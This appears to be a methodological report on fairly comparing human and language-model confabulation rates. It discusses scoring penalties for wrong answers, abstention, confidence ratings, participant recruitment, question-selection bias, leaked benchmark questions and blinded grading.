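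Koriat and Goldsmith explain these choices as a two-step process. First, a person finds their best answer and judges how likely it is to be right (monitoring). They then give the answer if that probability reaches a threshold, which they set according to what an error would cost. This rule matched 92% of the students' decisions. Their estimated thresholds averaged 0.61 when an error cost one shekel and 0.84 when it cost ten. The most profitable thresholds would have been 0.50 and 0.91, so the students adjusted too little to the size of the penalty.

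*No Special K!* (2007) offers a rival account based on signal detection theory, which researchers also use to score overclaiming tests. Its experiments used questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, and penalised errors by 0.25 or 4 points. Both theories treat the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as separate from the willingness to answer, so an evaluator doesn't have to choose between the theories.

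#### When permission doesn't help

Withholding answers improves accuracy only if people can tell which of their answers are doubtful. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 other students ordinary questions and deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently say is Sydney. The penalty for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a right one. On the ordinary questions, permission to leave blanks raised the share of given answers that were right from 28% to 75%. On the deceptive questions, it rose only from 12% to 21%.

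The deceptive questions were harder, but difficulty doesn't explain the result, because students reached 63% on other questions with about the same forced score. An "I don't know" option will therefore do little to lower human error on a test of popular misconceptions such as TruthfulQA.

The order of testing can also matter. Students who had to answer everything first set an average threshold of 0.75 in the free round, compared with 0.56 for those who started with the free round, though the difference was reliable only for the deceptive questions. An evaluator who wants both kinds of report should probably start with free report, then ask for a best guess on each blank, so that the free answers reflect what the respondent would normally have said.

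People and models also need to be told how precise an answer must be, since people can adjust what Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) call its "grain size". Otherwise, a person might write "the 1850s" where a model writes "1853", which has a greater risk of being wrong.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this encourages confabulation. Any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure, and developers use such scores to choose and adjust models. The paper examined ten popular benchmarks, of which nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

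The paper's remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a respondent's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Suppose t is 0.75. The penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer held with 60% confidence is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the respondent should withhold it. Under ordinary scoring the same answer is worth +0.6. An answer held with 80% confidence is worth +0.2 and the respondent should give it. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at this threshold as 2, which would put the break-even point at two-thirds.)

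Exams for people, including earlier versions of the SAT and India's JEE engineering entrance exam, have long used such penalties for wrong answers. Koriat and Goldsmith's payments follow the same formula, in which a penalty of 1 gives a confidence threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 10 gives 0.91. An evaluator who applies these penalties to a model can therefore start from published human results.

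AA-Omniscience subtracts one point per error, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. A model that is 55% sure gains by answering, although it will be wrong on 45% of such questions. A pharmacist would presumably want a much higher threshold.

### Whether models respond to stated penalties

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the remedy on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The instructions stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. For simplicity, the researchers gave partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty.

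The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At the two highest thresholds, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. A score below zero means that more than a quarter of a model's answers were wrong at the 0.75 threshold, and more than a tenth at 0.9. People aren't necessarily better at this. When an error cost ten shekels, the Haifa students would have broken even with one answer in eleven wrong, or 9.1%, but those who wrote their own answers were wrong on 11.9%. The students had easier questions, so the two results don't show whether the models or the students were more overconfident.

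Kalai and colleagues also had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. With ordinary questions, this reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the instructions stated the scoring, the procedure improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, the model had to pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

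Simply inviting a model to say "I don't know" can have a much larger effect than intended. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried several instructions on PopQA, a set of questions that emphasises little-known facts. In one version, they asked the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. In another, called I-CALM, they asked for a confidence rating, listed principles such as telling the truth, and announced 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 70% confidence. If the model abstained, they asked for its best guess in a second message. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini.

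| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 97% | 53.3% |
| "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22.0% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% |
| Keeping its most confident answers | 56% | 32.3% |

When asked to admit uncertainty, GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. An older Llama model answered only 0.2% of the questions, while a small Gemini model still answered 70%. The students in the burglary experiment gave almost as many right answers with similar encouragement as without it. The same instruction can therefore affect people and models quite differently, so giving it to both isn't enough to make a comparison fair.

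#### Objections to the argument

It is plausible that years of right-or-wrong scoring taught models to guess, but the survey of benchmarks is only indirect evidence for this. The experiments show only that models adjust when the instructions state the scoring. A direct test would be to train copies of the same model under different scoring rules and compare how often each one guesses when the instructions don't mention a penalty.

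Stated penalties also make a test unlike ordinary conversation, where someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine doesn't say that each error loses three points. People guess more in exams than elsewhere. A model might do well under a stated penalty and still make up answers when none is mentioned. An evaluator should therefore include a condition without scoring instructions for both people and models, and treat the results with penalties as a measure of how well each can withhold uncertain answers when asked.

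Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary, noting that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They still prefer stating a threshold to leaving the respondent to guess the penalty for an error. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also concedes that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores hedges and the size of an error.

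Better models will still have reason to guess, despite the more optimistic objection that they will know nearly everything. According to OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions have no available answer. A birthday that nobody recorded is one example, and it remains unknowable even though models have become much more capable since the paper appeared.

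### Comparing at the same share of questions answered

GPT-5 mini was wrong on 22% of its answers when asked to admit uncertainty and on 35.5% under I-CALM, but it answered half as many questions when asked to admit uncertainty. The error rates alone therefore don't show which instructions made it better at choosing what to withhold. I-CALM can be compared directly with keeping only the most confident answers, because both methods kept 56% of the model's answers. Keeping the most confident answers gave a slightly lower error rate for GPT-5 mini, while I-CALM gave the lower rate for Gemini when both methods kept about 70%.

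People and models can be compared in the same way. After free report, the evaluator asks for a best guess on every question left blank and a confidence rating for every answer. The evaluator then sorts each respondent's answers from most to least confident, calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on, and plots it against the share of questions answered. Machine-learning researchers call the result a risk–coverage curve. Koriat and Goldsmith drew similar curves for individual students and for groups, and marked where the respondents had actually stopped answering.

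In the earlier example, the person answered 50 of 100 questions and got 10 wrong, and the model answered 85 and got 15 wrong. Suppose the evaluator now has best guesses and confidence ratings from both.

| Share of questions answered | Person's wrong answers | Model's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 of 25 (8%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| 50% | 10 of 50 (20%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| 85% | 38 of 85 (45%) | 15 of 85 (18%) |
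| 100% | 51 of 100 (51%) | 27 of 100 (27%) |

The model has broader knowledge, so it does much better when both have to answer nearly everything. The person is more reliable when both give only their surest answers, because the model's most confident answers are hardly better than the rest. Here the curves cross just below 50%, so reporting only one point could make either side look better.

If people and the model answered different shares of the questions in free report, dropping the model's least confident answers until the shares match is safer than relying on guesses that people didn't want to give. The shares should come from answerable questions only, since every answer to an unanswerable question is false. For unanswerable questions, the evaluator can apply the same confidence cut-offs and count the false answers each side gave at or above them. Even when the shares match, people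 and the model may have answered different questions.

### What confidence ratings can add

Confidence ratings are useful for these curves only if they separate right answers from wrong ones. This is different from calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often someone is right. Someone who gets half the questions right and rates every answer at 50% is perfectly calibrated, but their ratings can't help them choose which answers to withhold. Someone who rates all their right answers at 41% and all their wrong ones at 40% is poorly calibrated, but could avoid every error by withholding the answers rated 40%. An evaluator should measure both calibration and how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

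Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what a model's stated confidence predicts. The model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing what would come next. It then chose whether to show the answer to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". In four models answering without reasoning, the ratings generally predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Reasoning models showed a similar pattern.

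People's confidence has the same bias. Among the Haifa students who chose from five options, the correlation (gamma, which runs from −1 to 1) between confidence and giving the answer was 0.93, while that between confidence and being right was 0.68. The students relied on their confidence more than its accuracy justified, presumably because they had nothing better to go on.

But the students' ratings seem to have been more informative. A gamma of 0.68 means that when one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right one has the higher rating about 84% of the time, excluding ties. For Kumaran's four models, the equivalent figures on multiple-choice tests ranged from 51% to 68%, where 50% is chance. The size of the gap is uncertain because the models' figures count a tie as half, which puts them at a disadvantage, and because the questions were different.

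Tied confidence ratings can also make a curve impossible to draw. On one of Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4 31B gave more than 98% of its answers a confidence of 100, so an evaluator can't pick out the half it was most confident in. The probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers distinguished right from wrong better than its stated ratings did, but many commercial models don't provide them and people have no equivalent. An evaluator can plot a second curve from these probabilities to show what a developer could achieve, but it shouldn't replace the curve based on the confidence ratings the model gives its users.

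A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who appears to have given it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, either as the model's own reply or as a suggestion from the user. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how they asked for the rating. Presenting answers as the user's made the models better calibrated. An evaluator who does this should also have people rate somebody else's answers, because otherwise only the people would see the answers as their own.

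Even a good confidence rating doesn't show whether a respondent would have stated the answer as fact. Someone who is 60% sure may answer in a pub quiz but keep quiet when a doctor asks about their medication. Researchers should therefore calculate the main confabulation rate from what people and models chose to say when they were free to abstain, and use the ratings to compare them at other levels of caution.

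## Choosing the people and the questions

A human baseline depends on who took the test and which questions they answered, and evaluators have often been careless about both. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, assessed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations against a checklist they based on research on measurement and AI testing. They found the methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models, which casts doubt on many claims that a model is "super-human".

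Wei and colleagues warn that small groups give noisy results, and they recommend calculating beforehand how many people a study needs. They also warn that recruitment methods can skew the sample, that pay can strongly affect people's performance, and that a test shortened to save money may no longer be comparable with the one the model took.

### What to disclose about participants

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) draws on this advice to set a standard for the reports that developers publish about their models. The standard is for tests of chemical and biological knowledge that could be misused, but its items on human participants would suit almost any comparison. The table below lists those items, with a reason each could alter a confabulation rate.

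| What to disclose | Why it could alter the rate |
|---|---|
| Number of participants | A few unusual people can shift a small group's average |
| Qualifications and field of expertise | People who half know a subject may guess more than people who know nothing about it |
| How the evaluator recruited them, and any likely bias | Experts from one research group may share habits of caution |
| Differences between the human and AI tests | Only one side may have had an "I don't know" option |
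| Time allowed and time spent | Hurried people have less chance to notice a doubtful answer |
| Resources, such as internet access | Search can replace a guess with a fact |
| Pay and other motivation | Some bonuses reward guessing |

McCaslin and colleagues also ask for the average human result with a margin of error, and for an explanation if there is no human baseline. Their standard covers only what a report discloses, so an evaluator could fully meet it and still have a poor baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found many details reported inconsistently and a few missing from all three.

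McCaslin and colleagues worry that people who don't try will set a low baseline and make a model seem more dangerous than it is. In a confabulation test, unmotivated people could shift the result either way. Some will type whatever comes to mind, which makes the model look better by comparison. Others will click "I don't know" on every question to finish sooner, which gives them an error rate of zero, though their low proportion of right answers will reveal what they did.

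### Which people

Amodei's remark was about "humans", so testing it requires a sample of the general public. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, arguing that real-world tasks need knowledge people usually develop through formal education. This education requirement is reasonable for measuring ability, but it excludes many adults, and an evaluator who adopts it should say so when describing the result.

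Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also suggest reporting what percentage of the sample a model outperforms. This would be particularly useful for confabulation because people's rates vary so much. Suppose half of a sample never invents anything and the other half gives false answers to 40% of unanswerable questions. The average is 20%, so a model with a rate of 15% beats the average but does worse than half the people.

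Someone deciding whether to trust a model about a medicine should compare it with a pharmacist, whom they would otherwise ask, rather than with the general public. Specialists are harder to find and cost more. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and design experiments, recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human score.

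Taking the best attempt makes sense for measuring what an expert can achieve, but it would greatly understate how often experts confabulate. If two experts each give false answers to 20% of questions, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 4%. Choosing the better answer each time would therefore make the measured rate a fifth of either expert's actual rate.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) uses a milder version of this method. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th-percentile score as the "human" score because they thought many low scores reflected a lack of effort. If answers are simply right or wrong, this method counts the "human" answer as right whenever about five of the 20 people were right. To measure how often people make things up, an evaluator has to average over everyone who took the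 test properly.

An employer deciding whether to use a model needs a third group, the people who do the job now. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, gives no human pass rate. It explains that the rate would depend on the people's experience, the time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work, none of which has a standard choice. This is a good reason for a general benchmark to omit the figure, but a particular firm doesn't have the problem because it already has its own staff, deadlines and review process.

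The firm can take a random sample of work done before anyone planned a comparison, as the UCSF researchers did with hospital stays, so that nobody was taking extra care because they expected to be assessed. It should also sample the grade of staff whose work the model would take over, which may be trainees rather than partners.

*GAIN* (2026), which tests workplace decisions about when to follow a rule, recruited online workers aged 23 or older with job experience, and excluded students and full-time homemakers. Seven people judged each of 1,200 scenarios. This is a sensible way to find out what workers in general would do, but few of the participants will have held the jobs in the scenarios they judged.

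### Recruiting, training and paying them

Online platforms can supply hundreds of people within days. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 424 fact-checkers from Prolific, who were paid £15 an hour and each answered about 18 questions in just under an hour. Fact-checkers are presumably more careful about unsupported statements than most people, so their error rate shouldn't stand for the public's. They could also use AI tools, provided they didn't rely on them exclusively, so the results are for people with AI assistance.

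Participants need to practise using the answer form, including the "I don't know" button, but should normally get no other training. In the burglary experiment, a few minutes of practice in asking themselves where a memory came from cut participants' false answers by a third. An evaluator who coaches people this way is no longer measuring how uncoached people perform, and should at least put the same advice in the model's instructions.

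Pay can also change how readily people guess. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good reporting with an imaginary study that pays experts $200 an hour, plus bonuses for scoring above 60%, 70% and 80%. Those bonuses would encourage effort on a test of ability, but on a confabulation test they would encourage bluffing, because a wrong guess is penalized no more than a blank and a correct one might lift someone over the next threshold. A flat fee avoids this. Any bonus should fall with each wrong answer, and the evaluator should give the model the same scoring rule.

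People who don't read the questions can badly inflate a survey's rate of false answers, and attention checks help identify them. The GAIN researchers inserted dummy scenarios that told workers which option to select. A question about an invented animal can't serve as an attention check, because someone who claims to have seen the animal may be careless or may be confabulating. Removing everyone who says so would remove the behaviour the test is meant to measure. The evaluator should use separate attention checks, fix the rule for excluding people before seeing any answers, and report the rate with and without those people.

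#### Participants who ask an AI

Ordinary attention checks no longer show that a person is answering, because language models pass them easily. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys about drones and privacy with 250 people in July and August 2025. They recorded typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs, and looked for signs that an AI had helped write at least one answer. In the basic version, they found such signs for under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for small paid jobs. All participants had an approval rating above 98% from earlier work, so a good rating offers little protection.

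These are estimates, since Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used an AI. They counted help with grammar as well as answers written entirely by a model. Other researchers have had the same difficulty. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) notes that software detectors, behavioural signs and participants' own admissions give different figures for how common AI use is.

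Even modest AI use by participants would distort a human baseline. Suppose people working alone would invent answers to 30% of unanswerable questions, and a chatbot would do so for 5%. If a fifth of the participants copy the chatbot's answers, the measured human rate falls to 25%. If four-fifths do, it falls to 10%, and the evaluator is mostly comparing one model with another.

Asking people not to use AI is easy and may help. Xu and Malkin found no sign of AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid it, but there were at most four suspected cases in the group they hadn't asked, so the difference could easily be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the answers. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, asking directly about AI use and including attention checks that need a written reply.

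People are probably more tempted to look up answers during a quiz than during an opinion survey, because facts are easy to find. Supervised sessions are safer for a closed-book test. If those cost too much, the evaluator can include a few real but extremely obscure questions. A participant who gets most of them right has probably searched for the answers.

### What one person's answers can support

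For *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) collected human confabulations to test software that detects false answers. One English-speaking non-expert wrote answers to 212 questions in nine fields, including medicine, finance and programming. The person wasn't supposed to know the answers and couldn't consult any source. Marín paired each false answer with a correct one of similar length, about 56 words on average.

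The false answers were often fluent. The person, asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, described a way of correcting misfolded proteins, but the tool cuts DNA. When asked about a type of American retirement account, the person invented a flat 15% tax on withdrawals. Marcus says he has never met anyone who made things up as outlandishly as ChatGPT. The person's answers show that someone can produce detailed technical nonsense on request, but not that people often do so unasked.

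The set works reasonably well for its purpose. Marín's simplest detectors pick whichever of two answers is closer in meaning to the question. They chose the correct answer over the person's false one 69% to 78% of the time, depending on the software, compared with 50% for guessing. On a popular set of false answers written by ChatGPT, they chose correctly 88% to 97% of the time. Developers who test a detector only on the ChatGPT set will probably expect too much of it.

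The set can't provide a human confabulation rate, because every answer in it is false by design and the person had no option to abstain. Even if abstention had been allowed, 212 answers from one person would be weaker evidence about people in general than one answer from each of 212 people. If the person had bluffed on 30% of the questions, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, but only for that person's own rate. Another person might bluff on 5% or 60%, and asking the first person more questions wouldn't reveal that.

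Patterns in the answers have the same weakness. Marín's detectors did better on subjects such as science (88%) than on subjects with a fixed format such as programming (57%). He may be right to attribute this to the kind of knowledge involved, but the gap could also reflect what this person happened to have read, since someone who knows a little biology can borrow its vocabulary for a wrong answer. Marín acknowledges the limitation and calls adding more people the most important next step.

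### Separating confabulation from ignorance

A person or model can have a high error rate because they often don't know the answer or because they seldom admit when they don't. To compare only how often they admit it, an evaluator has to ensure that people and models lack the answer equally often. An evaluator can try to do this in three practical ways.

The simplest approach is to ask about invented subjects, since neither the people nor the model can know anything about them. But some respondents are better than others at recognising a fake. A chemist, or a model that has read widely, may notice that an invented compound's name breaks the naming rules. The evaluator should therefore draw the inventions from many fields and mix them with real subjects that are equally obscure. Without the real subjects, a respondent who denies that anything unfamiliar exists will get a perfect score.

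Questions about invented subjects also don't capture the false answers people build on partial knowledge. In the burglary experiment, students who didn't give the right answer gave a false one twice as often when the detail they were asked about was in the video as when it wasn't. The second method therefore uses real questions, sorted by how likely each respondent is to know the answer.

Suppose a person and a model behave as those students did, giving false answers to 30% of the questions they have no information about and 60% of those they have partial information about. Each fails to answer 100 questions correctly. The person has no information about 80 of them and partial information about 20, while the model has no information about 20 and partial information about 80.

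| | Know nothing about | Half know | False answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 24 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 36 of 100 |
| Model | 6 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 54 of 100 |

The model and the people confabulate equally often on each kind of question, but their overall rates make the model seem much more prone to it. Comparing the rates separately for each kind of question removes this difference.

To sort the questions by how likely participants are to know the answers, an evaluator can first give the questions to a separate group from the same population and count how many people get each one right. Details about the participants also help, because a question about wound dressings may be easy for a nurse but too hard for a farmer. For the model, the evaluator can ask several rewordings of each question beforehand and require an answer each time. The attempts used for sorting shouldn't also count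 towards the final rate, because a single slip would then both move a question into the "unlikely to know" group and count as a false answer there.

The third method is to teach both the people and the model something new. An evaluator could write a history of an imaginary company, have people study it, and then ask about facts it contains and plausible details it leaves out. The evaluator would know exactly what the people and the model had a chance to learn. People learn at different speeds, so they could keep studying until they scored, say, 80% on practice questions.

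Teaching the model in a comparable way is harder, because text placed in its input stays available to it. A developer could instead train the model further on the history, which is closer to studying, but the extra training might also change how readily the model answers. For most evaluators, invented subjects are the best place to start because they are cheap and easy to grade. Sorted questions are worth adding if the budget allows, since people and models probably make up the most about subjects they half know.

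### How choosing hard questions biases the result

Benchmark builders often discard questions that models already answer correctly, because those questions no longer help rank models. This does little harm to comparisons between models, but it can invalidate comparisons with people.

Suppose a person and a model each miss 20% of 1,000 questions, and their misses are independent. Both get the same 640 right, each misses 160 that the other gets right, and both miss the remaining 40. The table shows how the result depends on which questions the evaluator keeps, even though the answers stay the same.

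| Questions kept | Number | Person wrong | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 20% | 20% |
| Those the model missed | 200 | 20% | 100% |
| Those the person missed | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Those the model missed and the person got right | 160 | 0% | 100% |
| Those either of them missed | 360 | 56% | 56% |

If the evaluator keeps only the 200 questions the model missed, the model is wrong on all of them and the person is wrong on 40, or 20%, even though neither one's answers have changed. Keeping every question that either one missed treats them equally but makes both look far worse than they are.

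Real errors aren't independent, since a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for everyone. If the person had missed half of the 200 questions the model missed, the error rates would be 50% for the person and 100% for the model, which is still a large false difference. The bias also shrinks if the model's errors were partly bad luck and it gets some of the questions right on a second attempt. A different model may do better still, but models often share weaknesses, so switching models doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

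The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions released in early 2025, rejected any question that a leading model could answer. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), GPT-4o then scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%. Those scores were low partly because of this filter. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) used a more lenient filter, accepting a question if no more than three of five models had solved it.

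An evaluator who needs more hard questions can avoid the bias by weighting. In the example, the evaluator could keep all 200 questions the model missed on its first attempt and a random 200 of the 800 it got right, then count each question in the second group four times. The model and the people then give fresh answers to all 400. On average, the weighted results will match those from the full 1,000.

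#### Humanity's First Exam

Google researchers chose questions in a similar way for *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The benchmark, introduced on 24 November 2026, has 544 questions and tasks in 136 families of four close variants, with each family developed from a seed question. The researchers made only about a fifth of the set public.

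This is a much weaker filter than rejecting everything a model can answer. With five models and four attempts each, a question has 20 chances to produce an error. Even if each model independently answered it correctly 98% of the time, it would have about a one in three chance of passing. The filter therefore favours questions that models occasionally miss as well as ones they always miss.

But the researchers also selected for human success. Reviewers kept a seed only if people could solve it easily without expertise and a model's failure would look absurd. That pushes the benchmark towards the fourth row of the table, where the model was wrong and the person right. A high human score would therefore be partly due to how the questions were chosen, and wouldn't show that people are generally more reliable than models.

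Questions that look easy still need to be tested on people. *BrainBench* (2026) has 100 questions meant to be trivially easy for people, and all eight models got three of them wrong in every attempt. Its researchers acknowledge that they have no formal human baseline. People fall for trick questions too, as the Moses question shows, so nobody can tell from the models' scores alone how large the gap between people and models is.

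Kelly and colleagues mainly wanted to measure consistency. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. When one success in four attempts was enough, these models scored 100%. When they had to answer all the variants in a family correctly on every attempt, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

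The strict score suggests that the errors cluster. Each family has four variants with four attempts each, or 16 answers. A model that got 97% of answers right, with its errors scattered at random, would pass only about 61% of families. The best models passed far more, so a small number of families must account for many of their errors. An average error rate would not show this, and a user with a task from one of those families would get correct answers much less than 97% of the time.

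Most of the failures were perceptual slips rather than confabulations in any useful sense. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudging a position, direction or path made up 31%, and miscounting objects 23%.

The family design is still worth borrowing. An evaluator could write four variants of each unanswerable question and count how many of these families drew at least one false answer. Each person and model should answer each variant only once, because people would remember their earlier answers.

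#### Leaked questions

Leaked questions bias a comparison in the opposite direction. A model whose training text included the questions and their answers may repeat answers it couldn't otherwise have produced. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 questions leaked and the model gets all of those right. If it misses 20% of the other 700, it makes 140 errors, for an overall error rate of 14%. It would appear to beat the person, who also misses 20% of new questions, by six percentage points without being any more reliable on them.

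*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looked for this effect in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. After the researchers reworded the questions, six models' accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. This suggests that the models partly relied on familiar wording. But rewording can also make a question harder, so people should answer both versions. If their accuracy fell by a similar amount, the models' drop would be weak evidence of leaks.

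Unanswerable questions can leak too, since a model may learn that invented animals are fake from a published list of them. People can have the same advantage if they took part in an earlier study, but the evaluator can ask them whether they did.

New, unpublished questions are the best protection. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping them private and having an independent party audit them. Rojas reports that 432 of the 544 items in Humanity's First Exam are private. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice biased selection, so the auditor should see both the questions the evaluator kept and those they discarded.

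## Grading the answers and analysing the results

Poor marking can produce the wrong result even when an evaluator has chosen the people, questions and conditions well. Graders may recognise a chatbot's prose and read it more sceptically, or overlook an error in one set of answers that they would count in the other. Even graders who treat both sets alike make mistakes, which can easily outweigh a difference of a few percentage points.

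### One definition and one answer key

Graders need a written definition of confabulation before they see any answers. It should explain how to mark hedged errors, vague but true answers and replies that reject the question, with examples from both people and models. It should also separate omissions from false statements, as the reviewers of the San Francisco hospital summaries did.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) shows how much graders can differ. Three doctors read answers to 70 real questions about medicines, some written by a hospital's drug information service and some by the 2023 version of ChatGPT. The doctors reported factual errors in 4, 5 and 12 of the service's answers and in 32, 23 and 39 of ChatGPT's. Their comments show they sometimes counted missing information as an error. Agreement between the doctors was 0.486 on a scale where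 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Inconsistent marking is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the service and ChatGPT, but it could hide or create a small one.

Graders should also use the same answer key for people and models. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked models for his biography and checked their answers himself. He then tested whether five models could do the checking when given a list of the false statements he had found. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, found 87.5% of the errors, and 99% of the errors it reported were real. But this method finds only errors already on the list. A list compiled from models' answers would miss mistakes that only people make, so people would look more accurate than they were. The key should instead give the true answers, and graders should look up anything it doesn't cover.

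### Hiding who wrote each answer

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) reports that raters had little preference between human and AI writing when it was unlabelled, but were biased against text labelled as AI. Graders can also form a belief about who wrote an answer when it has no label. In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, volunteers gave higher marks to answers they thought a person had written, although the chatbots' answers scored higher overall. Some volunteers may have assumed that the better answers were human.

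Deleting obvious clues isn't enough to stop graders from recognising a model's answers. Krichevsky and colleagues removed phrases such as "I am an artificial intelligence", but each grader still recognised at least 98.6% of ChatGPT's answers. Length was one likely clue, since ChatGPT's median answer had 186 words and the service's had 77.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a more thorough method. The researchers compared AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot, with the clinicians who saw the same patients. They cut each pair of diagnosis lists to the same length, had a model put all the treatment plans into one template, and checked 270 of the texts for changes in meaning. Graders then named the source correctly 59% of the time (error range 49% to 69%), which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

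Evaluators should ask graders to guess the source of each answer, and should treat a score far below 50% as a warning, as well as one far above it. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), physicians correctly identified the source of only 26% of 62 diagnostic texts. A score that low is unlikely to be chance. The physicians could probably tell the two kinds of text apart but mistook each for the other, so any prejudice against AI would have lowered the human's marks.

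Hiding whether a person or a model wrote an answer is easy when the answer is a name or a date, because the evaluator only has to standardise spelling and capitals. Longer answers need the same plain layout, without bullet points or bold type, and a similar length. Giving people and models the same word limit beforehand is safer than shortening their answers afterwards, since a cut can remove an answer's only false statement.

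Editing can also remove hedges. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* hid the source by deleting the chatbot's disclaimers and its advice to see a professional. In a confabulation test, a similar edit could turn "I'm not certain, but maybe 1912" into a confident error. A model that rewrites answers may also correct a mistake or introduce one.

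*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) used a model to rewrite complaints in a standard style while keeping every fact, claim and request at its original strength and certainty. It then tested whether strengthening or weakening the facts of a complaint still affected the decision after rewriting. An evaluator can similarly plant known errors and hedges in some answers and check whether they remain after editing. Someone who isn't grading should also compare a sample of edited answers with the originals.

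### Long answers and harmful errors

Graders should split long answers into claims before judging them for truth. The splitting rule has to be the same for people and models, because "she was born in Lyon in 1950" can count as one claim or two, and the choice changes the confabulation rate. The rule should also cover errors that follow from earlier ones. If someone names the wrong university and then describes its campus, graders could count one error or several.

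As with the hospital summaries, readers have to consider length when comparing raw error counts. Monperrus ranked models by their number of false statements, although the longest biography was eight times as long as the shortest. The shortest had no errors and the longest had at least ten, so length may explain part of that difference.

Some errors also do much more harm than others. ChatGPT told Krichevsky's hospital that Actrapid, an insulin, was a painkiller. The worst errors in the drug service's answers were omissions, such as not mentioning a raised risk of bleeding. Krichevsky and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's errors were generally much more serious. That is plausible, but a different investigator picked out the worst errors from each source, so nobody judged both sets blind.

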